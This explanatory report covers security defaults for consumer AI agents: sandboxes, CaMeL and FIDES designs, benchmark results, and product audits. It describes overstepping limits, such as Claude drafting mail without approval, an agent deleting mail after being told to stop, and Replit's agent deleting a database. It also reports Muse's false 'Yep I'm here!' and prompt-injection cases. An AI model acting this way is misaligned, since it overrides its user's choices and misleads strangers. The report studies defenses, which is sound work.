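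A second reply is that fixed limits can't make every decision. A sandbox can stop Ruth's assistant from sending any mail, but if it allows mail, it can't judge whether a particular reply is what she wanted. Trębacz and colleagues describe auto-review as trading determinism for expressivity, the ability to take meaning and circumstances into account. The same trade-off affects some rules that sound absolute. Anthropic has told its reviewer never to approve sending secrets to outside services, even if the user asks, but a model still has to recognise when an action would do that.

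Ordinary software can also help reviewers by testing a command before they judge it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which the user asked for a specific command that did unexpected damage. In one, a database update also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both commands, though the test used a substitute model as the reviewer. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. The report showed that the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough reason to block the command. The check took about three seconds. It works for actions that software can try on a copy, but Ruth's assistant can't test in advance how a stranger will use her flight details.

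## Can the tool be confined so that a wrong action does little harm?

Confinement limits what any action can reach, so a mistake by the agent, the user or an automated reviewer does less damage. The reviewer, by contrast, has to be right about each action. Confinement works best when the agent can do its whole job inside the limits. Ruth's assistant can't, because it has to work with her real mail and money. Researchers have therefore also looked for ways to limit how text written by strangers can influence an assistant that reads it.

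### How a sandbox works

A typical sandbox for a coding agent works like this:

1. Before the task starts, the product gives the operating system a list of the folders the agent's programs may read, the folders they may change, and the network addresses they may contact.
2. The agent produces a tool call that runs a program. The surrounding software starts the program inside the sandbox, and anything that program starts is inside too.
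3. When the program tries to open a file, the operating system compares the file's location with the list. If the location isn't there, the program gets an error.
4. All network traffic leaves through one gateway, which drops any connection to an address that isn't on the list.
5. Passwords and access keys stay outside. The gateway can add a key to an approved request on its way out, so the agent can use an account without holding a key that it could leak.

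None of these checks depends on a language model. A planted instruction may trick the agent into trying to upload its user's tax return, but the operating system only compares the location with a list of allowed ones. The sandbox can still fail if it has a bug or if the list allows too much. For example, if the list includes a site where anyone can open an account, an attacker can use an account there to receive stolen files.

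This arrangement suits programming because most of the work happens in one folder. In OpenAI's sample, Codex seldom needed to leave its sandbox. But Ruth's assistant could run on a separate computer that holds none of her files and still forward her mail to a stranger. The gateway would allow the connection because her mail provider has to be on the list.

### A sandbox for a browser

A browser agent is harder to confine because it acts through clicks and keystrokes. A rule that allows clicks only at certain screen positions would be useless, since the same position may hold a "Read" button on one page and a "Delete" button on the next. Blocking particular sites isn't reliable either. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) describes an agent that could not open a certain site directly but reached it by searching for it and clicking the result.

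The ceLLMate sandbox checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. For example, if a user asks an agent to buy something on Amazon for at most $50, the order has to reach Amazon as a request, whatever the agent clicks. Each website publishes a list of requests and their effects, called an agent sitemap.

1. A model reads the user's request, before the agent has opened any web page, and picks the smallest set of ready-made permissions that covers it. Here they would include viewing the cart and placing an order of up to $50.
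2. The user sees these permissions in a dialog and confirms or changes them.
3. A browser extension compares every request with the permissions and blocks the rest.
4. When the agent tries to place the order, the extension reads the total from the checkout page and blocks the order if it exceeds $50.

To test the enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, a site where programmers store code, including deleting projects and giving the attacker access to them. The ceLLMate sandbox blocked all 12. But every attack needed an action that the user's task didn't require, and the researchers acknowledge that ceLLMate can't prevent misuse of an action it allows.

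It would also require website owners to write sitemaps and keep them up to date. The researchers wrote the one for GitLab by hand. Users have to name the site in their request. The system gives no access for a request like "purchase a coffee maker", and would presumably give none for "book a ride to the airport". That is a fail-safe default, but a new user might conclude that the product doesn't work.

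### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

Ruth's assistant has to read strangers' emails, but those emails needn't influence which actions it takes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

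One way to confine an agent is to fix its plan in advance. The agent chooses its tool calls from the user's request alone, then carries them out regardless of what it reads along the way. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can still change the email's contents.

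Another design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model finds an email address, for example, ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR. The privileged model can then tell the software to send a message to VAR without seeing the address, and the software fills it in when sending.

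Restricting what the quarantined model may return makes the tool safer still. Suppose an agent has to collect this month's invoices and mail them to the accounts department. The quarantined model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then only get itself included with the invoices, which its author could have achieved by sending a real invoice.

A third design, context minimisation, deletes text once the agent no longer needs it. For example, a car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's message into a database search and then delete the message before writing its answer. If the message also contained an instruction to offer a huge discount, that instruction would be gone by the time the chatbot quoted a price. This mostly protects the dealer from the customer, though it could also help someone who unknowingly pastes an attacker's text into a chat.

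### CaMeL, line by line

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines a fixed plan with a quarantined model and tracks where every piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on a robust solution to prompt injection in two and a half years, and that this paper finally made progress.

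In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short computer program. For Ruth's request to read her inbox, answer an invitation and book a ride, the program might look like this in simplified form, where `reader` is the quarantined model:

```
mails   = get_unread_mail()
summary = reader("Summarise these messages", mails)
invite  = reader("Find the lunch invitation", mails)
flight  = reader("Find tomorrow's departure time", mails)

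if calendar_is_free(invite.date):
    send_mail(to=invite.sender, text="Thanks, I'd love to come!")
else:
    send_mail(to=invite.sender, text="Sorry, I can't make it.")

order_car(to="airport", arrive_by=flight.time - 2 hours)
show_user(summary)
```

The privileged model writes all of this before anyone opens an email. Another piece of ordinary software, the interpreter, then runs the program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it controls the data:

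1. The interpreter calls each tool itself and stores the result. The privileged model never sees the result.
2. It attaches two tags to every value. One records the value's sources, and the other records who may read it.
3. When the program computes a new value from old ones, the new value inherits their tags. The summary therefore carries the tags of all forty emails.
4. Before each tool call, a small function, the policy, receives the tool's name, the details of the call and their tags. It allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

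In the email, the attacker asks the assistant to copy Ruth's booking to a "travel desk". This may well mislead the quarantined model, but the attack fails regardless, because that model has no tools and no line of the program sends the booking anywhere.

A cleverer email could trick the quarantined model into giving the travel desk's address as the sender of the invitation. The program would then use that address as the recipient in a line that sends mail. The tags would show that the address came from an email anyone could have written. A policy that accepts only recipients Ruth named or has in her address book would refuse the call. It would also refuse a reply to the friend if Ruth had never saved the friend's address.

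CaMeL doesn't stop the attacker from lying. Suppose the fake travel notice says that the flight has moved from nine in the morning to noon. The quarantined model repeats this in the summary, the program orders the car three hours too late, and Ruth misses her flight. The program still ran as planned and sent nothing to a stranger. A policy could require departure times to come from the airline's verified address, but somebody would have to anticipate the need for that rule.

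An attacker can also influence which of the planned branches the program takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. If a stranger puts an event in Ruth's calendar on the day of the lunch, the program will decline her friend's invitation.

The protection has another gap when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applications. It got the data from a second agent and passed the summary to a third, which sent the messages. All three used CaMeL, but the summary still contained a planted instruction. The third agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so it emailed the applicants' data to the attacker as well. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

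CaMeL checks calls one at a time, so it may block a later step after an earlier one can no longer be undone. For example, it could send Ruth's acceptance and then block the car order. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks the whole program before any of it runs. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of that path and can rewrite the plan. This works only for rules that the software can check without the contents of the emails.

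### Two labels and one rule

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that labels data and restricts where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built at Microsoft around two labels. One marks data as trusted or untrusted. The other marks it as public or private and, if private, specifies who may read it.

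When the agent combines data, the result always takes the stricter label. Anything made partly from untrusted text is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result. An email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients, so the airline's message has the readers {Ruth, airline} and the attacker's has {Ruth, attacker}. A summary of both is untrusted, and only Ruth may read it.

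One useful rule lets the agent send a message if no untrusted text influenced its decision to send it, or if every recipient is already allowed to read everything in it. The table applies this rule to three requests.

| What the assistant wants to do | Decision free of untrusted text? | Recipient may read the contents? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the flight time to Ruth's sister, as Ruth asked, without having opened any email itself | Yes | No | Allowed |
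| Open only the friend's invitation and reply with the date it mentions | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Open the attacker's email and send the booking to the travel desk | No | No | Blocked, or referred to Ruth |

The software can apply this rule without understanding the emails. However, the rule would also let the attacker obtain a reply that revealed nothing new, such as "Yes, I agree to the price." A vendor that wants to prevent this can require both conditions, but then the assistant would also have to ask Ruth before answering the friend.

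The labels would soon leave an ordinary agent unable to act, because a single untrusted email would make everything it did afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model, much as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planning model read hidden text when necessary, but the model then loses its trusted status.

The planning model can also send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question. If Ruth wants any meeting requests added to her calendar, the planning model needs only a yes or no on whether there is one. A vendor may decide to trust an answer that short, because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into a yes or a no. The quarantined model then fills in the details of the meeting, which could still be false. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. Their basic rule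 wouldn't prevent this.

### What this costs in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the usual test for these designs, has 97 harmless tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and team chat, along with planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The table shows the share of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o, now an old model, completed when nobody attacked them.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
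|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with labels and rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

After removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent and none on either agent with rules. But with each task weighted equally, FIDES completed only about 52% of tasks, compared with about 82% for the ordinary agent. Some of these failures were by design. For example, several banking tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid.

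Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it performs comparably to an unprotected agent on AgentDojo. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of up to 30% for such designs, including CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on a different set of 112 professional tasks. Performance fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points with the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models seem to be better at planning around what they can't see.

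Better models also resist more attacks without help. On a version of AgentDojo for several cooperating agents, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without it. CaMeL is still useful because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, whereas a real attacker can adapt, and a strong model's resistance isn't guaranteed.

### How many questions remain

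Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to the protected agents, because the tests don't let them ask the user for permission. In practice, an agent could ask about any action that breaks a rule and perform the rest without asking. They counted the approvals that agents would need to complete AgentDojo's tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals in total, and FIDES needed 18.8.

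The same paper introduces PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES that takes the rules into account when it plans. PRUDENTIA also gives the user a second way to override the rules. Besides approving a single action, she can endorse a piece of untrusted text, which the agent then treats as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, she can endorse it once instead of approving ten actions.

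With a newer model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of the tasks and asked 19.2 questions, about one for every four tasks it completed. FIDES completed 75.7% and asked 36.8 questions. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the tasks without asking anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

These are far fewer questions than developers get from a coding agent in manual mode. But the researchers counted the questions without putting them to real people. They assumed the user would approve the harmless actions and stop the attacks, and the evidence on permission prompts gives little reason to expect that. A mistaken endorsement can also do more harm than a mistaken approval. Approving a bad action permits only that action, but if Ruth endorses the fake travel notice, the assistant may follow every instruction in it.

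Browser agents need more help from their users. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of labels to web pages, where a shop's prices may appear next to a stranger's review. They built 28 interlinked test sites and ran 56 harmless tasks on recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. To test the worst case, they let the attacker choose a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. No attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the tasks, depending on the model. But each completed task needed an average of 1.84 approvals, again from an imaginary user who never made a mistake.

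Website owners have to supply the labels. On sites the user trusts, SPIDES treats unlabeled content as trusted and public. If a shop forgets to label its customer reviews, the agent therefore trusts them, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default.

### Plans that have to change

Ruth's program is written for an inbox that contains what she expects. If the airline has cancelled her flight and emailed her two alternatives, the fixed plan has no step for that. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mostly from Nvidia, argues that useful agents must be able to change their plans, and their permissions, in the middle of a task. Programmers can write branches for a few foreseeable problems, but not for everything that might go wrong.

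Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan or new permissions, so fixed-plan designs may have higher completion rates on the benchmark than they would in an ordinary inbox.

Fixed rules have a similar problem. One of CaMeL's rules for the benchmark allows a payment only if the user named the recipient. Xiang and colleagues point out that this blocks a request to pay the bill in a certain email, because the account to pay appears only in the bill. The rule can also be too lax. If a user asks an agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a particular shop, the agent may look up the price online and find an inflated one on an attacker's page. The rule would allow the payment because it checks the recipient but not the amount.

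But an agent that can change its plan in response to an email gives the email's author some influence over the plan. The paper proposes letting a model judge each change after seeing only the current plan and the proposed change in a fixed format, without the email that prompted it. Ordinary code would make every decision that doesn't require understanding language. Like Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from its reviewer, withholding the email probably reduces accuracy somewhat. The paper reports no experiments with the proposal.

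Xiang and colleagues accept that such a system can't guarantee security, and aim instead to make attacks harder. They also think a person will always need to answer some questions. If a user asks for a summary of her urgent emails, even a perfect model can't determine whether "urgent" means a deadline tomorrow or a message from her mother. They compare the agent to a new human assistant, who asks many questions at first and fewer later. Ideally, most of these questions would come at the start of a task, when the user is still paying attention.

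### Actions that the user can take back

Even if nobody can reliably tell a good action from a bad one in advance, a product can make bad actions easy to undo. Felt and colleagues' first question about phone permissions was also whether an action could be undone. An assistant could write drafts instead of sending mail, move messages to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, and spend only up to a limit. Ruth would benefit without having to change any settings.

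Of these defaults, the recycle bin probably has the fewest drawbacks. It doesn't inconvenience the user when the agent is right. It would have let the safety researcher whose agent deleted her messages recover them, and it would have preserved the evidence of the theft in the simulated email task by Li and colleagues. But the agent must not be able to empty the bin, because a hijacked agent that can delete a message can usually delete it from the bin too.

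Drafts let Ruth see the actual recipient and the full text before anything leaves her account. This protects her only if she looks carefully, and in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, even people who saw the exact details approved many unsafe requests. If the assistant leaves her twenty drafts every evening, she may soon send them all unread.

A delay, such as the untested countdown that Yan suggested, requires less of Ruth because the message goes out unless she objects. It would help most with mistakes she would notice by herself, such as an acceptance for the wrong day. Notice of the pending message has to reach her outside the inbox the assistant controls. Some actions can't wait, such as ordering a car when she is already late.

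A spending cap works without Ruth's attention, but a badly designed one is easy to get around. Meng and colleagues note that an agent allowed to place orders under $50 could place two orders of $49, so their sandbox can count orders and allow only one.

They also tested whether models could fill in the details of such permissions from a user's request. For 32 shopping tasks, the best of three models chose the right permissions and filled in every detail in 31 cases, and the other two did so in 26 and 27. A common mistake was leaving out a detail, such as the quantity. A low cap the vendor sets for everyone doesn't depend on a model interpreting the request correctly, though it would occasionally prevent someone from getting a ride.

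Software can make almost any change to files reversible. *Flowsh* (2026) describes YoloFS, a system that holds an agent's file changes until the user has reviewed them. According to *APPA* (2026), other research systems, including DeltaBox and Crab, can save the state of running programs so that the user can restore it.

None of this extends beyond the user's own computer. A bank may refund a payment, and a driver may accept a cancellation, but a stranger who has read Ruth's flight details can't be made to forget them. This is Whitten and Tygar's barn door property, which applies to assistants as much as to encrypted email, so a safeguard against leaks has to act before the message is sent.

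## What do consumer products do by default, and who is responsible?

Recycle bins, drafts and spending caps protect Ruth only if her assistant has them on by default. Researchers who examined commercial products in 2026 found that most relied on asking the user, and that some settings didn't work as labeled. Two incidents that year show how such gaps can cause harm, and they have intensified a disagreement about how much users should have to do to protect themselves.

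### Five products on a test account

Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, using a new account for each. If a product let users grant permissions, they connected a Gmail account made for the purpose or gave it access to a folder. They then asked for tasks that needed this access, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated them under each available setting. Finally, they revoked the access and checked whether it was gone.

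| Agent | How it handled permission | What the user couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | Asked by default, but sometimes skipped the question | Make it always ask |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to a folder | Withdraw the access within the app |
| ChatGPT (chat) | Asked before every action that a permission covered | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Acted in a remote browser without permission settings | Set any limits on the browser |
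| Codex | Asked by default, with an optional automated reviewer | Use the reviewer for some tools only |

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. According to the browser's log, the software had marked the request as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They saw the same behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

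The "Needs approval" label was wrong, because a model sometimes decided for the user. A user who chose that setting had no sign of this and could prevent it only by blocking the tool entirely. An unsent draft does little harm, though, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

Claude Cowork made it hard for users to revoke access they had given the agent. A new session started without the old permissions, as the app's warning implied, but earlier sessions stayed in the history and kept theirs. Reopening one gave the agent its old access again, including permission to delete files. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could revoke that access only by uninstalling the app or, on some computers, through the operating system.

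ChatGPT was strictest in ordinary chats, where it could do the least. There it asked about every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, where it controlled a browser on a remote computer, it opened Gmail without asking.

These products change quickly. In the autumn, OpenAI launched dots, and Anthropic began making its automated reviewer the default in most Claude apps. Michael and Roesner had observed automated review under the "Needs approval" label before Anthropic made it official. Outsiders can test an announced reviewer more easily than a hidden one, but users who don't read announcements may not notice the difference.

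Even a working revocation button can only stop future access. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes University of Toronto professor Ebrahim Bagheri, who points out that an agent with access to a credit card can read the whole transaction history within seconds. The user can disconnect the card afterwards but can't take back what the agent has seen. Similarly, users can stop a dot and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but this doesn't automatically delete what the dot has already received, and they have to request that separately. For someone like Ruth, the decision to connect an account therefore matters more than any later decision to disconnect it.

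### What most products rely on

Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang found the same problems in a survey of 18 commercial web agents for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. As Michael and Roesner summarise their findings, permissions were often too coarse, and options for withdrawing them were missing or deceptive. The access that took effect also differed from what users had selected on the screen. Cowork's folder permission is an example, since starting a new task appeared to start afresh while the old session kept its access.

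*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counts the safeguards in 21 deployed systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during the task, and 14 let users write rules. None labelled data as trusted or untrusted, an approach many researchers favour, and by the paper's count none used a model to check each action against the user's request.

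The paper concludes that agent security is mainly a problem of interaction between people and agents. It argues that companies working independently all kept people involved because they had learned from experience that this was more reliable. It also argues that some of the necessary information is known only to the user, so no model can supply it, however capable. In one study it cites, agents that could ask clarifying questions completed up to 74% more tasks than agents that couldn't.

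The second argument is stronger than the first. Companies may rely on approval prompts because they are easy to build, and a safeguard that 15 companies use can still fail, as it did for most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment. The count is also out of date, because Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default in Claude Code a few months later. The finding about clarifying questions is more convincing, because Ruth can answer "Which invitation do you mean?" from what she already knows, while a permission prompt often requires her to judge a technical risk.

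The paper also found that "always allow" buttons and session-wide permissions only widen what an agent may do, and that none of the 21 systems had a principled way to narrow it again. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database during development work. The paper attributes the accident to a sandbox whose limits were too wide from the start, because they let the agent change live data.

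### A buyer at the door

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on September 8, 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users talk to it in something like a text thread while it works on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. An agency report in TechCentral's *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026) said Meta had released Muse despite internal objections, after staff reported that the agent had bypassed guardrails and exposed users' photos.

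Later that month Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The main account of the evening is a message from Muse itself, which Robb published as a screenshot and Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, summarises. Together with later reports, it gives this sequence:

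1. Robb gave Muse his building's address as the pickup location, and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages.
2. A buyer made a low offer. Muse accepted it, gave him the address and agreed to a pickup.
3. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit.
4. At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!"
5. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse sent him an apology, again from Robb's account.

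David Singleton of the Muse team first responded that in similar reports, Meta had always found that Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb disputed this and said Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) suggests how both of them could be right. EconoTimes isn't a major outlet and takes part of its story from the Guardian, so the details deserve some caution. It reports that Robb went through the activity with Meta and learned that his "Allow Always" covered a reply template containing his address. He had thought that answering questions and inviting a buyer to his building were separate permissions. Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls".

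If that account is correct, the controls worked as Meta had designed them, but the design was flawed. Muse treated all Marketplace messages as the same kind of action, sent through the same tool, so one tap authorised both "Yes, it's still available" and "Come to this address tonight". Under Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, the software should ask when a user hasn't decided, and Robb had never decided whether strangers could come to his home.

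Muse did have a checkpoint in the right place. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* describes a second program on the same machine, Sentinel, which has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user when it judges that necessary. According to EconoTimes, Meta also describes separate checks for sending email and making purchases. Robb's standing permission was apparently enough to let the Marketplace messages through. A default based on the consequences of each action could have let Muse answer routine questions without asking, but required it to ask before agreeing to a price or giving out a home address. Robb would have had to answer one or two prompts per sale.

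Muse had permission to send messages, but "Yep I'm here!" was false, and no permission setting would have addressed that. A sensible default would stop an agent from telling strangers where its user is unless the user has just told the agent their location.

Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer. That may help sellers who read it, but anyone who taps through without reading would still grant the broad permission.

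### An inbox and a forgotten instruction

After the incident, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. Whether such an instruction holds depends on what enforces it. Summer Yue, who led alignment research at Meta's AI laboratory, had discovered this in February 2026, when her agent deleted her mail.

Yue described the incident in posts on X. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation grew so long that the software condensed it and dropped her instruction to wait. The agent started deleting messages and continued after she told it from her phone to stop, until she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

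Two defaults failed here. First, the agent could delete mail without confirmation, and the only safeguard was an instruction in a conversation that the software could shorten. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* makes the same criticism of products that let users write rules in plain language and rely on the agent to follow them, describing this as no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. A program outside the model could have held every deletion until Yue approved it, however long the conversation became. Second, Yue had no stop command that worked from her phone. A user who notices an error in time needs a way to interrupt the agent without going through the model that is making the error.

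Yue was an expert on this kind of risk and tested the agent first, but her test inbox was too small to trigger the fault. Ruth would probably have used the agent on her real inbox without testing it.

### When an expert's tool spreads

OpenClaw came with unusually wide access. Asimov Addendum's *Dangerously Skip Permissions* compares it to Claude Code with full control of the computer and every permission check turned off. This access made it impressively capable. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, once accidentally sent it a voice message before it supported voice messages. The agent transcribed the message and replied within a minute by downloading a speech-recognition model, a step that a cautious default would have stopped.

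Attackers could exploit the same freedom. Asimov Addendum reports that the head of one AI company extracted secret access keys from an OpenClaw agent in five minutes by emailing it. Users could extend the agent with "skills", packages of instructions and scripts from a public marketplace. Researchers found 341 skills, about 11% of the marketplace, that relied on malware for Mac computers, and the most downloaded skill contained spyware. Such agents can often install skills without asking, so a user might never have chosen the one that infected her computer.

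A programmer may accept these risks knowingly, and can run the agent on a spare computer with a separate email account. People without that background have started using it too, though it is unclear how many. Researchers have already built a guided security check for them. Those who never change the default settings are left with ones that an expert chose for convenience.

Muse and dots offer the general public the same kind of always-on assistant, and Sataua reports that downloads of Muse soared after its launch. Both run on their own computers in the cloud, so a mistake is less likely to damage the user's laptop than with OpenClaw's defaults. This doesn't protect the accounts a user connects, which is where Robb and Yue had problems.

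### Protections that users have to find

Some companies offer stronger protection to people who look for it. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts the features an attacker could use to send data out. For example, it limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages, so the owner of a site never receives a request that might carry stolen text. This would have defeated an attack like Ayush Paul's, which used a separate link for each letter. OpenAI presented the mode as an optional setting for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives, and said most users didn't need it.

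Some developers also let an agent browse while logged out, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The agent then works without the user's passwords or open accounts. A planted instruction may still mislead it, but the agent can't read the user's mail or approve access to their files. Hossen's attacks on consent screens worked because the user was already signed in.

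Companies have good reasons not to impose such modes on everyone. When logged out, Ruth's assistant couldn't read her inbox or charge a ride to her account, so it couldn't do anything she asked for. Lockdown Mode also removes useful functions, and people who find a product too limited will switch to a less secure one. A company can reasonably argue that few of its customers will ever interest a skilled attacker.

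That argument applies better to a spy who spends weeks on one target than to prompt injection by mass email. Opt-in protection also tends to miss the people who need it. Few regular users in Grosse and Ebert's survey knew they could keep their chats out of training, and that setting is probably better known than Lockdown Mode. Those who turn on such modes are probably already more careful than average.

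The choice can vary by task. Summarising a news article or comparing prices requires no account, so an agent could start logged out and ask the user to sign in when the task needs it. Signing in to a particular site for a particular purpose would then work like the file picker. Users would have to sign in more often, and no one seems to have tested how much of that they would tolerate.

Companies can change a default for everyone at once. On July 7, 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that let anyone create pictures of a person from photos on that person's public Instagram account. Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) reports that the feature was on by default for public accounts and that Meta didn't notify the people in the pictures. To protect themselves, people had to learn about a tool they might never have used and then opt out. Meta removed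 the feature for everyone three days later, so no one had to opt out anymore.

### Who should do the work

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its June 2026 brief it calls agent security a shared responsibility and divides the work as follows:

- Developers of models train them to resist prompt injection and help others to build safeguards.
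- Deployers, the companies that offer agents to the public, provide sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, logs.
- Providers of tools and other software supply parts that agents use.
- Outside services, such as shops, may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do.
- Users decide what to use an agent for and how much access it gets.

The Frontier Model Forum says that agents can do more damage when users grant them more permissions, and that companies should therefore teach users to manage agents safely. It acknowledges that approval prompts may create an illusion of oversight if users click through them.

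The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks software makers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. It published this guidance, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, with partner agencies from several countries in 2023 as part of its Secure by Design campaign. The agencies say products should be safe against common attacks as delivered, at no extra charge, and should warn customers who move away from the safe settings. Many makers publish a "hardening guide", a list of settings that customers should tighten after installation. The agencies would prefer a "loosening guide", which explains what customers can relax and the risks of doing so.

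The guidance is voluntary and predates consumer agents, but it is easy to apply to them. Lockdown Mode is a hardening measure, since the customer has to find it and turn it on. An assistant with secure defaults would instead start with narrow access and explain the danger when the user widened it.

The two positions differ on Robb's case more in emphasis than in theory. Robb chose "Allow Always" and would have been safer if he hadn't, but that button was all he controlled, and he couldn't tell from its label what it did. Only Meta knew that the permission covered a template with his address in it. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that guidance should match the layers each party directly controls, and by that standard most of the responsibility in this case falls on Meta.

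Teaching users is also the part of the shared model with the least evidence. Technical skill didn't help people notice compromised agents in the study by Li and colleagues, and developers who knew of security problems were no more careful with approvals. The brief suggests limiting an email agent to trusted senders or approved recipients, which would have protected Ruth from the fake travel notice. Few users will set up such a limit themselves, but a deployer could turn it on by default for every customer.

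The makers' responsibility also has limits, because some decisions depend on facts they can't know. No company can tell whether Ruth wants to go to the lunch, so she has to decide, and her assistant should ask her in terms she understands. Outside services also have their own interests. Amazon, as Constantin mentions, has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, so users can't authorize it to shop there.

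### What EU law will require

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act turns part of CISA's position into a legal duty. Manufacturers must supply hardware and software products with a secure default configuration, based on a risk assessment, and let users reset a product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a custom-made product, but the Act has no such exception for consumers. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, manufacturers must also switch them on by default and give users an easy way to opt out.

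The Act entered into force in December 2024, but most of its requirements, including the one on defaults, apply only from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since September 11, 2026. A product already on the market by the 2027 date has to meet the design requirements only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. Assistants change so often that they may soon lose this exemption, though not every update counts as a substantial modification.

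Whether the Act covers an assistant's cloud service depends on how people use the assistant. The Act covers "products with digital elements" and their remote data processing. The manufacturer must have designed that processing, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product must need it to perform one of its functions. If Ruth uses an app on her phone, the app can do almost nothing without the company's servers, so the Act probably covers both the app and the processing on those servers. If she opens the same assistant on a website, she may have no product in the Act's sense, and the service would probably fall outside it. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, sets security duties for many cloud providers, but it mainly concerns how they protect their own systems and services and has no equivalent rule on consumers' default settings.

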